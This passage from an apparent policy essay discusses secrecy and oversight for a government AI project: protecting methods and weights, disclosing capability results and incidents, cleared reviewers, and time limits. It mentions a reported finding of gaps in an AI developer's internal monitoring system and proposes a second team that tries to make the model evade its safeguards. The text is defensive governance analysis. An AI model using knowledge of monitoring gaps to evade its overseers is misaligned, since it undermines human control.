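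**Training methods** are harder to protect because researchers carry them in their heads. The Seitz task force advised concentrating secrecy on the late stages of development, which suggests protecting only methods that a rival could use immediately. But an AI method may go from an idea to a trained model much faster than a weapon goes from a laboratory to a factory, so officials would have little time to decide which methods to protect.

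A law against publishing such methods might also fail in court. Mark and Scher think courts would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license for his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be speech, but an appeals court did not extend this to code written only for machines, which left the law unsettled. Even if courts upheld the law, a rival might discover the same method independently, so officials should ban publication of a method only if briefly delaying rivals would be worth the slower research.

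**Dangerous-capability results** show whether a model can, for example, help someone attack a power grid. Defenders need the conclusion in time to prepare. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they published the remedy but kept the attack method secret. But a rival can learn what is possible from the conclusion alone and be encouraged to try it. When there is no defense yet, a public warning may help attackers most, and officials would do better to tell only the people working on a defense.

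Incident reports are worth sharing because other developers may have the same fault in their systems. But managers who expect bad publicity may record fewer incidents, much as fear of punishment led a supervisor at Mayak to hide a mistake in 1968. Developers could first share reports confidentially, without naming the staff involved, and publish them after fixing the fault. They would also need a deadline for publishing, or a report could stay secret indefinitely if the fault is hard to fix.

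**Safety techniques** should usually be public, since a rival's accident could harm everyone. Publishing them carries some risk, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to a hostile army. Some techniques are also hard to explain without revealing how a system works. According to Hatz, a 2024 study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Developers could publish a general technique but withhold the details of how they applied it to a particular model.

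### Outside reviewers, time limits and a second team

Reviewers with security clearances could examine material that the public can't see. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found gaps in that system in October 2026 after getting deep access. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps affecting its working safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. Reviewers therefore need the right to return and check the fix after a developer says it has solved a problem.

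Reviewers also need access from the beginning and a way to make officials respond. Gary Christle got neither on the A-12. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that would require the project to stop. The project would also have to present evidence of safety before starting each new stage, so reviewers wouldn't bear the whole burden of proving danger. The Center for a New American Security expects voluntary information-sharing with the government to become less adequate as it costs companies more, which is a reason to require access by law.

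Cleared reviewers can't publish all their evidence, and the government that runs the project might also decide who keeps a clearance. Congress could partly protect reviewers from that pressure by giving them separate funding and a right to appeal if officials revoked their access. It could also require a public summary of their conclusions, though officials could still remove details from it.

Time limits would stop secrets from lasting simply because nobody got around to releasing them. Under a schedule like the Pentagon's twelve-year one, AI methods could be obsolete long before their release. A one-year limit would make officials explain why a method still needed protection, though they might approve extensions automatically, especially if they were blamed for leaks but not for delays. A fixed date also makes little sense for weights, because a model that can help someone build a weapon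 doesn't become safe after a year. The table therefore ties the release of weights to what people can already download.

A second team could check the project's work without sharing its assumptions. The best historical precedent is probably the Allied teams that attacked their own side's ciphers. The second team could similarly try to make the project's model evade its safeguards, or repeat the project's most important safety tests. This would cost much less than building a second atomic bomb program, because the team could test a copy of the model instead of training its own.

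Each copy gives spies another target, so both teams would have to meet the same security standard. They should also have different managers and no reward for beating each other to a more powerful model. If both relied on the same AI system for the analysis, they could miss the same problem, so the second team would need to use a different system for some tests and have people design and check the most important ones.
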